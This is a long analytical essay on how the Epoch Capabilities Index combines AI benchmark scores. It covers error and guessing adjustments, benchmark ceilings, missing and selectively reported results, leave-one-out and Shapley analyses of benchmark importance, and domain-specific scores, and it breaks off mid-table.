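Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the problems. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 40% of those in Tier 4 had errors. A raw score of 40% on Tiers 1–3 therefore becomes 70%.

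The adjustment needs an accurate error rate, and errors can take a long time to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human checks, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. If an AI model has scores on both versions, Epoch uses only the score on the new version.

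Small mistakes in estimating the error rate matter most when scores are near the ceiling. The 19 problems corrected or removed in Tier 4 are 38% of the original 50, slightly below the 40% that Epoch uses for rescaling. An AI model with a raw score of 58% would have an adjusted score of 97% with the higher error rate and 94% with the lower one. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, these scores correspond to capabilities 3.5 points apart.

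Rescaling scores to correct for guessing makes the average guessing score zero but doesn't remove the variation from luck. On 100 questions with four options each, an AI model that only guesses scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. After rescaling, the average is 0% and the standard deviation is 5.8 points. In the ECI's formula, however, noise almost disappears near zero. If the noise is 10 points at the midpoint, it is only 0.6 points at an expected score of 0.1%, so a lucky guesser's score can count as strong evidence of ability.

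### Requiring scores in the middle of the range

Epoch AI also excludes AI models with fewer than four adjusted scores between 10% and 90%. Based on the published curves, ARC-AGI should count towards the four for AI models with aggregate scores between about 135 and 156, and WeirdML for those between about 118 and 173. An AI model at 174 should score just over 90% on WeirdML, so WeirdML would not count towards its four. If new benchmarks arrived too slowly, the rule would start to exclude the most capable AI models, as well as those too weak to reach 10% on four benchmarks.

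The rule excludes AI models that don't qualify, but those that do keep all their results, including those near 0% and 100%. This guarantees that each included model has some informative results, but doesn't reduce the effect of saturated benchmarks on its score. Epoch's scores for single domains, such as mathematics, require only two benchmarks in the domain with adjusted scores between 5% and 95%. A single domain has fewer benchmarks, so a stricter rule would presumably leave many AI models without a score.

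Ho and colleagues applied a similar range to individual scores when they simulated whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They generated artificial scores and kept only those between 5% and 95%. The simulations therefore don't test how well the method works with scores below 5% or above 95%, which are common on real benchmarks.

### Estimating the ceiling

Another option is to let the fit find the ceiling. Multiplying the curve by a maximum, *c*, gives

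expected score = c × σ(α(C − D))

If the fit sets the maximum score, *c*, at 97%, a strong AI model that scores 97% has done exactly as well as expected, so the missing 3% no longer lowers its capability estimate. Ho and colleagues note that errors can make scores level off below 100%, but neither their equation nor the ECI's includes such a maximum. The four-parameter method that Zhou and colleagues used includes a maximum for each question.

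A benchmark's ceiling is hard to estimate until several strong AI models have reached it, because until then a low ceiling and a gentle slope look alike. Even afterwards, the scores don't reveal why progress stopped. Suppose five models level off at 60% because none of them can read diagrams. The fit could set the ceiling at 60%, which would make it impossible for a sixth model that reads diagrams well to score 80%. Akhtar and colleagues would call this benchmark stagnant rather than saturated, but someone has to check the questions to tell which it is.

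### Repairing and retiring benchmarks

Epoch has begun checking benchmarks more generally through Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project that Stewart (2026) announced in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. The project is meant to be a consistent source of information about benchmark quality, and it sorts benchmarks into three categories: verified, flawed and not enough information. A "flawed" verdict is a reason for caution, but rescaling requires an actual error rate.

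Designers can often repair a benchmark once they know about its flaws. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated checks on the answers. A repaired benchmark is in effect a new one, so scores from before and after the repair need separate curves.

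The most drastic remedy is to stop using the benchmark. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, partly because many of its tasks could mark a correct solution wrong, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A replacement can have the same fault, and one LessWrong post about the decision is titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. Epoch still runs SWE-bench Verified for the ECI.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers plan in advance to revise, expand or retire a benchmark once it no longer shows a statistical difference between the best AI models. This rule suits a leaderboard of the best models, but in an index that goes back to 2023, it would remove tests that still separate weaker models and help link old models to new ones. Dropping only the scores near the ceiling would be more selective, but it would create a bias, because a model that passed the cut-off by luck would lose its score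 while an equally capable but unlucky model would keep its lower one.

### Measuring how much room is left

Designers who want to replace a benchmark before it saturates need to know how much headroom it has left. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for 158 benchmarks, using the technical reports of 117 AI models. The index was first published in February 2026 and later extended to AI models released up to April. It combines three measures with roughly equal weights: how well a benchmark separates AI models, how much headroom it has, and how widely developers report results on it for capable AI models.

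Headroom has two parts:

- Current headroom is 100% minus the average score, with more weight on the scores of more capable AI models. Each AI model's capability comes from its win rate against others on all the remaining benchmarks, so a benchmark has no say in the weights used to judge it.
- Projected headroom is 100% minus the plain average score plus 30 days of improvement at the recent rate.

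The final figure is 80% current headroom and 20% projected headroom. The projection does not work quite as intended. For Humanity's Last Exam, projected headroom is 67%, higher than the current 62%, although progress should reduce it. This happens because the projection starts from a plain average of scores, which weaker AI models lower by more than a month of progress adds. The error makes little practical difference, since changing the 80–20 split hardly affects the ranking.

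The table shows some of the results, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Separation of AI models | Headroom | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1 |
| ZeroBench (visual puzzles) | 0.52 | 0.87 | 7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.12 | 16 |
| Tau2-bench Telecom (customer service) | 0.90 | 0.11 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 0.39 | 0.09 | 140 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.34 | 0.04 | 155 |

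Tau2-bench Telecom has almost no headroom but separates AI models very well. Its average score is close to 90%, and the scores span 64 percentage points even after the top and bottom tenths are excluded. It has little room to measure further progress by the best AI models, but it still separates the rest. ZeroBench has the most headroom in the table but separates AI models less well, because most of them score near the bottom of its scale. Across all 158 benchmarks, the rank correlation between headroom and separation was only 0.46.

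Zhu and colleagues checked the index against seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated and five in active use at the frontier. The saturated group averaged 0.23 overall and the frontier group averaged 0.61. The result is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy, since anyone who follows AI could have sorted the two groups without an index.

The separation measure can count tiny score differences as real, a weakness that matters most for saturated benchmarks. Half of the measure is based on the share of pairs of AI models whose scores differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's observed range. If all the scores lie between 96% and 97%, a difference of 0.03 percentage points is enough to count. HumanEval, an old programming test in the saturated group, gets the maximum score of 1.00 on this half, based on only four models.

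## Missing results and the benchmarks that link the rest

A benchmark with results for only four AI models is an extreme case, but every benchmark in a large index is missing some results. Ho and colleagues had scores for only 19% of their table, about seven per AI model. Two AI models ranked next to each other may have hardly any benchmarks in common. A benchmark can't directly affect the capability score of an AI model that wasn't tested on it, so the important benchmarks are different for each AI model.

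With so few scores, one more can make a visible difference. Suppose seven equally informative scores put an AI model's capability at 160, and it then gets an eighth that implies 170 on its own. The estimate rises to about 161.3. With four existing scores it would rise to 162, and with 40, to only 160.2. The shift is larger if some existing scores are close to 0% or 100%, because such scores carry little information. If four of the seven carry almost none, the new score is one of only four useful ones and raises the estimate by 2.5 points, half the gap between the last two records.

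Ho and colleagues left out AI models with three or fewer scores for this reason. When they required less overlap, most capability estimates stayed similar, but more models had estimates far higher or lower than expected.

Missing scores can favour some AI models over others, because models have different strengths and weaknesses. If models differed only in general capability, missing scores would just make the estimates less precise. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. If mathematics benchmarks supplied three-quarters of the information about it and software benchmarks the rest, its overall score would be about 168.5. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 165.5.

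This affects new AI models most, because their results arrive gradually. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document on testing and risks that accompanies a release), Anthropic says METR and Epoch AI both tested the model before it came out. Outside leaderboards usually have to wait for the release, so an early capability score would have to rely mainly on the 13 benchmarks Epoch runs itself. On Epoch AI's list, six of those 13 are mathematics tests: four versions of FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition. If only the new versions of FrontierMath are counted, four of the remaining 11 benchmarks are mathematics tests. Few of the 32 outside leaderboards are about mathematics. An early score would therefore probably overstate the ability of a model that is better at mathematics than at other things.

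### Direct and indirect importance

A score is directly important if it changes the capability estimate of the AI model it belongs to. It is indirectly important if it changes the benchmark's estimated difficulty or slope, because that changes the capability estimates of the other AI models with results on that benchmark.

The indirect effect of one score is usually tiny. Suppose a benchmark already has 35 equally informative scores, and a new AI model's score on it suggests a capability 10 points lower than the model's other results do. The benchmark's estimated difficulty rises by about 0.3 points. Another AI model with results on seven equally informative benchmarks, including this one, gains about 0.04 points. If the benchmark had only three earlier scores, its estimated difficulty would rise by about 2.5 points and the other AI model would gain about 0.4.

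The indirect effect is much larger when a whole benchmark is inaccurate, and it can affect AI models that were never tested on that benchmark. One ECI point is a twentieth of the estimated distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two AI models that anchor the scale. If the benchmarks that connect them made this distance look 10% too large, every other gap on the scale would be about 9% too small. The five-point gap between the last two records would be 4.5 points, and progress at the frontier would be about 12.7 points a year instead of 14.

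### Two groups joined by one benchmark

A single benchmark can be the only link between two groups of AI models on a scale. In an invented example, three older models have capabilities of 128, 130 and 132, and three newer ones have capabilities of 148, 150 and 152. Each group took several benchmarks that the other did not, and all six models took one linking benchmark, with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. The middle older model scored 12% on the linking benchmark, and the middle newer model scored 88%.

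The separate benchmarks measure the gaps within each group very well, but they provide no evidence about the gap between the groups. That comes entirely from the link:

gap = (L_new − L_old) / α, where L = ln(score / (1 − score))

Here *L* is −2 for the older group and 2 for the newer one, so the gap is 4 / 0.2, or 20 points. The table shows how problems with the linking benchmark change the gap when everything else stays the same.

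| What happens to the link | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Fitted correctly | 20 |
| Slope estimated at 0.25 | 16 |
| Slope estimated at 0.16 | 25 |
| Newer AI models all score 5 percentage points too low | 18 |
| 10% of answer keys are wrong and nobody notices | 17 |
| Removed | could be anything |

None of these errors would show up in the rankings within either group. The slope is also easy to get wrong. The AI models within a group are so close together that their scores on the linking benchmark should differ by only a few percentage points, and noise can easily hide the true slope. The estimate then depends heavily on the prior.

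If nobody had run the linking benchmark, we could add 50 points to every capability and every difficulty in the newer half of the table without changing any predicted score. The least-squares fit that Ho and colleagues used would still return an answer. Because it penalises extreme estimates, it would probably place both groups around the same centre and make the newer AI models look about as capable as the older ones. The Bayesian fit should instead give an extremely wide interval for the gap between the groups, which better reflects that the scores don't determine it.

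Even a perfectly fitted link leaves some uncertainty. If the noise on the linking benchmark is 10 percentage points at the midpoint and shrinks towards the ends, as Epoch assumes, the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points. With ten AI models in each group instead of three, it would be 1.4. More AI models wouldn't help if all the newer ones had the same problem, such as a poor scaffold (the software that gives an AI model its prompts and tools), but a second linking benchmark might. Errors also build up along a chain of links. If one link joins the AI models of 2023 to those of 2024 and another joins those of 2024 to those of 2026, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, the standard error for the whole distance is 3.5 points.

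A steep benchmark links two groups of AI models well only if the groups are close in capability. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty. If they are equally noisy, ARC-AGI is better at linking a group 10 points above that difficulty to one 10 points below, despite its narrower range. If the groups are 20 points above and below, which puts them about three years of progress apart, WeirdML is slightly better because almost all ARC-AGI scores are then near 0% or 100%. WeirdML's low slope makes it a rather weak test of any one model, but lets it compare models that are far apart in capability.

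AI models can also link benchmarks. Running an older AI model on a new benchmark may hardly change that model's own capability score, but it ties the new benchmark's difficulty to the older part of the scale. The real index has many partial links of both kinds. Ho and colleagues say that the benchmarks Epoch runs itself overlap a fair amount, with many of the same AI models evaluated on a large fraction of them. Epoch also uses a consistent setup for these benchmarks, whereas the outside results generally come from different scaffolds. Epoch's own benchmarks therefore probably matter more to the scale than their number suggests, particularly those, like GPQA Diamond, that have been around since 2023.

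### Developers choose what to publish

Most gaps in the table don't cause bias. Testers skip FrontierMath for very weak AI models and WinoGrande for very strong ones because of how capable the models are, not because of whether they would have scored unusually well or badly for their capability. Gaps can cause bias when a developer sees the scores before deciding which ones to publish.

Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, each of which measures capability with a standard error of 2 ECI points, and publishes the five on which its AI model looks best. If the ten results differ only by luck, the published five overstate the model's capability by about 1.5 points on average. The standard error calculated from five results is only 0.9 points, so the published interval would often exclude the true value. Adding five unselected results cuts the overstatement to about 0.7 points.

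Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick their scores, and says its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce the effect because they report results regardless of outcome. These results dilute any cherry-picked scores but don't remove them. The benchmarks that depend on developers' reports are mostly old tests, so selective reporting should mainly distort the lower part of the scale and affect recent AI models less.

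Part of the distortion shifts from AI models with exaggerated scores to those without. If every developer publishes a score on some benchmark only when the result is flattering, the fit underestimates the benchmark's difficulty. The exaggerated scores then look normal, so the AI models that earned them gain little from that benchmark, and an AI model with a score that isn't exaggerated looks weaker than it is.

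Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this, and of developers training AI models for particular tests. They took 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later and called nine of them "optimized-for" because at least one leading developer had publicly reported a result on them. They then estimated each AI model's capability separately from the two sets. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for set, or roughly 3 points on the ECI scale. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, though at their own rate of 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth. The difference wasn't statistically significant, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large (p-values between 0.10 and 0.37).

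This is weak evidence that the problem is small. With only nine or ten benchmarks on each side, the test could probably detect only a difference of about five months of progress or more. It also can't separate selective reporting from training aimed at the benchmarks, and Epoch AI ran some of the optimized-for benchmarks itself, which gave developers no chance to hide bad results on them. Epoch mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those that anyone can download) train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far these models are behind the others.

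Developers also choose how to run a test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed some of GPT-6 Astra's scores between the first and final versions of its launch announcement. OpenAI's spokesperson said the fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the available model's performance, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run. Three percentage points in the middle of ARC-AGI's curve correspond to about 0.6 ECI points, while going from 95% to 98%, read directly off the same curve, corresponds to 4.5 ECI points.

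Epoch's own procedure has a mild version of this problem. If an AI model has several scores on a benchmark, from different levels of thinking effort or different companies hosting it, Epoch takes the highest. This is sensible if the aim is to measure the AI model's best performance, but an AI model tested in five settings is more likely to get a high score by luck than one tested once. If the five settings are equally good and each score has 2 points of random noise, the highest will be about 2.3 points too high on average. That error corresponds to 0.4 ECI points in the middle of ARC-AGI's curve and 1.2 on WeirdML.

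### The developers' internal versions

At least two developers have their own versions of the ECI. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index (OECI)" among the contents of a review of OpenAI's system card. Anthropic introduced its version, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI uses Ho and colleagues' equation with about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

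Most of the internal benchmarks presumably have results only for Anthropic's models, so the table resembles the invented one with two groups. Anthropic says the connection between internal and external scores is sparse, "relying on a small number of overlapping evaluations and models", and warns that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with the public ECI. The hundreds of internal benchmarks can measure the gaps between Anthropic's models quite precisely, but most add nothing to the comparison with OpenAI's or Google's models.

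Anthropic uses the index to check whether its own progress is speeding up. It plots the capability scores of its best AI models over time, fits one straight line up to a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. This ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous AI models marked the breakpoint.

The sparse link to other companies' models shouldn't affect the ratio of the two slopes much. A bad link could shift all of Anthropic's scores up or down together, or stretch the gaps between them, without changing that ratio. The ratio depends much more on the link between Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the company's older ones. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so its score was especially uncertain.

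A small error in the newest score can change the ratio a lot. Suppose progress had been 12 points a year, and the newest AI model came out six months after the last one and scored 12 points higher. The ratio is then 2. If the newest score is 3 points too high, the true ratio is 1.5.

Anthropic checked whether every new AI model looks like a break in the trend when it has just come out, in which case another apparent break would mean little. To do this, it refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then. It also reports that the ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed families of benchmarks.

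The greatest uncertainty in Anthropic's internal index is the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic says that a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Claude Mythos Preview's strengths. It used only the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks, and concedes that this "natural" selection also affects the result. A company probably tracks the skills it is trying hardest to improve. If so, its internal index would rise faster than one built from benchmarks outsiders chose.

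## Leaving benchmarks out and refitting

Anthropic checked its trend by removing families of benchmarks and recalculating its index. Doing the same with one benchmark at a time, which statisticians call leave-one-out analysis, is the most direct way to find out how much each benchmark matters. Slope, noise, missing scores and overlap all affect the result, so nobody has to measure them separately. For an index like the ECI, the procedure is:

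1. Fit the index to all the scores. Record every AI model's capability, interval and rank, and the rate of progress.
2. Delete all the scores from one benchmark.
3. Refit the index to the remaining scores.
4. Put the new results on the same scale as the old ones.
5. Compare the two sets of results, restore the benchmark and move on to the next.

The ECI has 59 benchmarks, so leaving out each one in turn takes 59 extra fits. Each fit takes a few seconds with the original least-squares method, so all 59 take only a few minutes.

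The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong, because every fit has its own zero and unit. Ho and colleagues fix their scale with a single benchmark, WinoGrande, so they would need a different anchor to refit without it. Epoch anchors its scale to two AI models, which remain when a benchmark is removed, but their estimated capabilities can change. For example, removing a benchmark might lower GPT-5 by one point relative to every other AI model. Epoch's scale fixes GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so the 19-point gap between them would be stretched back to 20. An AI model at 174 would then rise to 176.3, even if the removed benchmark had no bearing on that model.

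Another option is to shift and stretch the new scores to match the old ones as closely as possible across all the AI models. GPT-5's score would then fall by about a point and the others would hardly change. But the stretching would partly hide any real change in the rate of progress.

Removing a benchmark can also leave an AI model with fewer than the four scores between 10% and 90% that it needs to be included in the ECI. If the AI model drops out, every AI model below it moves up a rank. Ranks are therefore comparable only among AI models that qualify both with and without the benchmark.

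### Scores, ranks, uncertainty and trends

The same removal can look important or trivial depending on which result we compare. If the errors on different benchmarks are independent, and we keep the remaining difficulties and slopes as they were, the effect on one AI model's capability is

change = share × (estimate from the other benchmarks − estimate from this benchmark)

where the share is the benchmark's share of the information about that AI model. In the earlier example, ARC-AGI implied a capability of 147, WeirdML implied 155, and the combined estimate was 148. ARC-AGI supplied 87% of the information. Removing it raises the estimate by 0.87 × 8, or 7 points, while removing WeirdML lowers it by 1 point.

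Suppose both benchmarks had implied 148. Removing either would leave the estimate at 148, but removing ARC-AGI would still raise the standard error from 1.8 to 5. Removing a benchmark that implies the same score as the others doesn't change the estimate, however informative the benchmark is, so comparing only scores would make ARC-AGI look uninformative.

Removing a benchmark is more likely to change an AI model's rank when other models have similar scores. Epoch AI's table of record-setting AI models puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, each with an uncertainty interval about six points wide. If a removal moved one of these scores by a single point, the two models could swap places. The same change would not affect the rank of a model whose score is far from the others.

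Removing benchmarks can change the measured rate of progress without changing any model's rank. If it stretched all the gaps between scores above 150 by 10%, for example, recent progress would look 10% faster.

The effect also depends on whether the other benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are held fixed or refitted in the third step. Holding them fixed shows how much an AI model's score depends on its own result on the removed benchmark, so a model without such a result keeps the same score. Refitting them shows what the index would look like if the benchmark had never existed. The results can be very different when one benchmark is the only link between older and newer AI models. Removing it with everything else fixed leaves the gap between the two groups unchanged, because the other benchmarks' difficulties were estimated using its results. After a full refit, the remaining benchmark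 results no longer determine the gap.

A full refit can make the index look more certain even though it uses less data. If the removed benchmark's scores were inconsistent with the rest, the remaining scores fit together better, and the Bayesian version of the ECI may estimate less noise in the remaining benchmarks than before.

### When benchmarks mask each other

Leave-one-out analysis can seriously understate how much duplicate benchmarks affect a score. Suppose three equally precise benchmarks measure one AI model. Two are duplicates that each imply a capability of 160, and the third is unrelated and implies 150, so the average is 156.7. Removing one duplicate lowers the average only to 155, but removing both lowers it to 150.

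Dropping either duplicate lowers the average by 1.7, to 155. Dropping the unrelated benchmark raises it by 3.3, to 160. By this measure, each duplicate is half as important as the unrelated benchmark. But dropping both duplicates lowers the average by 6.7, twice the effect of dropping the unrelated benchmark. Dropping one duplicate at a time understates their importance because the remaining one provides the same evidence.

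Masking gets worse with more copies:

| Copies that imply 160 | Average with one benchmark at 150 | Drop one copy | Drop the benchmark at 150 | Drop all the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155.0 | −5.0 | +5.0 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 156.7 | −1.7 | +3.3 | −6.7 |
| 5 | 158.3 | −0.3 | +1.7 | −8.3 |
| 10 | 159.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 | −9.1 |

If a score includes ten copies of the same benchmark, someone who removed one benchmark at a time would conclude that none of the copies mattered, although together they almost completely determine the score.

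Dropping either of two benchmarks can also change the score even when dropping both doesn't. If three benchmarks imply scores of 150, 160 and 170, dropping the lowest raises the average by 5 and dropping the highest lowers it by 5. Dropping both leaves the average at 160, because the two effects cancel.

The obvious remedy is to remove related benchmarks together, as Anthropic did. The ECI includes four versions of FrontierMath, for example, and removing them one at a time could badly understate their combined contribution. Removing related benchmarks together requires deciding which ones are related. Trying every combination avoids that decision but requires many more refits, since 59 benchmarks form 1,711 pairs and 32,509 groups of three.

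### Shapley values

Shapley values are a more systematic answer to masking. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide the gains of a group among its members. For a benchmark, the Shapley value is the average change it makes when it joins every possible subset of the others:

φ_b = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with b) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of benchmarks, *S* runs over all subsets that don't contain benchmark *b*, |S| is the number of benchmarks in *S*, and *v(S)* is the capability estimate from those benchmarks. Weighting by the factor in the first bracket gives the same result as adding the benchmarks one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the estimate changes when *b* is added.

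We also need a starting value for an index with no benchmarks. If we start the AI model at 150, the example with two duplicates gives:

| Order of arrival | First duplicate | Second duplicate | Unrelated benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, unrelated | +10 | 0 | −3.3 |
| First, unrelated, second | +10 | +1.7 | −5 |
| Second, first, unrelated | 0 | +10 | −3.3 |
| Second, unrelated, first | +1.7 | +10 | −5 |
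| Unrelated, first, second | +5 | +1.7 | 0 |
| Unrelated, second, first | +1.7 | +5 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +4.7 | +4.7 | −2.8 |

The three values add up to 6.7, the rise from the starting value of 150 to the final average of 156.7. Each duplicate now counts for more than the unrelated benchmark, because in some orders it is added before its copy and is credited with evidence that leave-one-out analysis never attributes to it.

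But these results depend heavily on the starting value. If we start at 140 instead, each duplicate gets +8.1 and the unrelated benchmark's effect changes sign, to +0.6. No starting value is obviously right for the ECI, whose prior on capability is almost flat.

Shapley values also don't correct the index for duplication, because they divide up its result whether or not the index is sensible. If the two duplicates were a single benchmark, its value would be +7.5 with a starting value of 150. As separate benchmarks, they have a combined value of +9.4 because the average counts their evidence twice.

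Calculating them exactly for the whole ECI is impossible in practice. Its 59 benchmarks have about 6 × 10¹⁷ subsets, which would take 18 billion years to fit even at one fit per second. Researchers can sample random orders instead. A thousand orders would take 59,000 fits, or about two days at three seconds each. If researchers hold the difficulties and slopes fixed, exact values are often easy to calculate, because each AI model's estimate then depends only on its own scores. An AI model with seven scores has only 128 subsets to check. But holding them fixed leaves out a benchmark's effect on the rest of the scale.

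Shapley values weight every order of adding benchmarks equally, so they include indices of one, two and three benchmarks, which are too few for any AI model to qualify for the ECI. They also depend on what we choose *v* to measure. A benchmark can have a large Shapley value for GPT-5's score and one close to zero for the rate of progress. Because a benchmark raises some AI models' scores and lowers others, averaging its Shapley values across models can cancel out real effects unless we average the absolute values.

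### Random subsets of the original benchmarks

Ho and colleagues refit their index to 100 random selections of benchmarks. Across these refits, the median rate of progress among the best AI models was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 in the main fit, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64. They did not report removing benchmarks one at a time.

That interval is narrow enough to rule out progress being an artefact of a few benchmarks, but it still leaves the rate of progress fairly uncertain. The same relative spread around the ECI's 14 points a year would be about 11 to 16 points. Under Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into METR time horizons, the interval runs from a doubling every 5.2 months to one every 3.5 months. They do not state what fraction of the benchmarks each selection left out. This makes the result harder to interpret, because dropping a tenth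 of the benchmarks should change the estimate much less than dropping half.

Adding older data had a bigger effect. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. When Ho and colleagues included about 100 earlier benchmark results, the estimated rate of progress fell to 0.42 units a year, just below the interval from the random selections. The rate presumably fell because the trend line covered some slower years. The capability estimates of individual AI models barely changed. GPT-5 went from 2.65 to 2.61, and GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62.

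They also tried different anchor benchmarks, and two AI models as anchors in place of a benchmark. Changing the anchor benchmark made little difference to the estimates. This was almost guaranteed, because the anchor sets the scale's zero and unit, and that choice affects only the mild penalty on extreme values. The test is a useful check on the penalty, but it is little help in judging how much any benchmark matters.

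Ho and colleagues also left benchmarks out when they fitted the index separately to those that leading developers report and those they do not. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher in the fit to the reported benchmarks. To put the two fits on one scale, they included the same anchor benchmark in both, and they repeated the comparison with each benchmark as the anchor. For each anchor, they divided the other benchmarks into random halves 100 times and measured the difference between the halves. The average p-value was 0.22, so roughly one random division in five gave a difference at least as large as the one between reported and unreported benchmarks.

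The result is better evidence about small indices than about selective reporting. With about ten benchmarks in each half, the choice of benchmarks can easily shift the average AI model by 0.12 units, or about 3 ECI points, relative to the anchor. An equal shift in all the AI models wouldn't change their ranks, but some would surely move more than others.

The trend can stay steady while individual scores change, because these changes tend to cancel out. Suppose removing benchmarks shifts the scores of ten record-setting AI models up or down at random, typically by 2 points each. If the models' releases are spread evenly over two years, the rate of progress typically changes by only about 1 point a year. But two models that were 0.8 points apart, like Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, would swap places 39% of the time.

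The changes may also be systematic. If leaving out some software benchmarks lowered every Claude model by 2 points and raised every OpenAI model by 2, the lead could pass from Anthropic to OpenAI while the best AI models kept improving at the same pace. The random selections therefore support using the ECI to track overall progress much more strongly than using it to rank close competitors.

### Scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

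Epoch also publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The mathematics and software scores each leave out every benchmark outside their domain, which is in effect a very large removal. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method. For mathematics, Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes of the mathematics benchmarks fixed at their values in the general index. It then finds the capability that best fits each AI model's mathematics results, using least squares with a small penalty on extreme values, and rescales these capabilities to the usual two anchors.

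Holding the difficulties and slopes fixed makes a mathematics score comparable with a general one. A mathematics score of 160 means an AI model does as well on mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

It also means that the scores can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software. If every model began improving twice as fast at mathematics, the general fit would give the mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes, and mathematics scores would keep rising at the general pace. The scores can still show that one company's models have become unusually good at mathematics compared with other companies' models.

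In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. The overall score includes the mathematics benchmarks, so the four-point gap understates the difference between mathematics and everything else. If mathematics supplied a third of the information about GPT-6 Astra, removing the mathematics benchmarks would lower its overall score by 2 points, to 164. That would erase its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, unless Claude Fable 5.1 also lost points.

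It probably wouldn't have lost many. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models have usually scored higher on software than overall, and lower on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

A gap of one point may not mean much, because Epoch uses least squares for the domain scores but a Bayesian fit for the general score. Switching between those methods changed strong AI models' scores by about a point on average. Using the same method for both would give a cleaner comparison.

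Epoch uses a separate procedure to compute uncertainty intervals for domain scores. It takes about 1,000 plausible sets of difficulties and slopes from the Bayesian fit. For each one, it draws ten random samples of each AI model's results in the domain and refits the model's capability to each sample. Each sample is as large as the original set of results, but can repeat some results and leave out others. The interval is the middle 90% of the roughly 10,000 estimates.

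With ten benchmarks in a domain, each one is missing from about 35% of the samples. With only two, the minimum that Epoch accepts, half of the samples contain just one of them. If the two benchmarks imply capabilities of 165 and 175, the interval covers at least that range. If both imply 170, the interval reflects only the uncertainty in their difficulties and slopes, even though two benchmarks can easily agree by luck.

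Cybersecurity needs a different approach because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch adds 34 of them, refits the whole index by least squares, and then calculates scores from the cybersecurity benchmarks alone. Epoch shows these scores alongside general scores from the ordinary index, so a gap between a model's two scores partly reflects the use of two different fits. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cybersecurity score but no general one.

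Epoch has used the cybersecurity scores to compare open-weight and closed models. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed ones from six to seven months earlier.

### Near-ties and the mix of questions

Removing benchmarks from an index is much like removing questions from a benchmark, and researchers have far more data on questions. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether small gaps between AI models survive a change of questions. They used five benchmarks and models from five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

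Some questions favour a particular family of AI models. For example, Llama models might get a question right more often than Qwen models of equal ability. Test designers call this differential item functioning. Zheng and Yang estimated these differences and kept the half of each benchmark's questions with the smallest ones. They weighted the remaining questions to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. They divided the AI models into two groups by owner and ranked each group using questions chosen with the other, to avoid choosing and testing questions on the same models. They also drew 1,000 random sets of questions with the same size and mix to see how much of any change came from using fewer questions.

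The overall rankings hardly changed. Their rank correlations with the originals were between 0.90 and 0.95, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, swaps were common:

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Swapped, questions with small family differences | Swapped, random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
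| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
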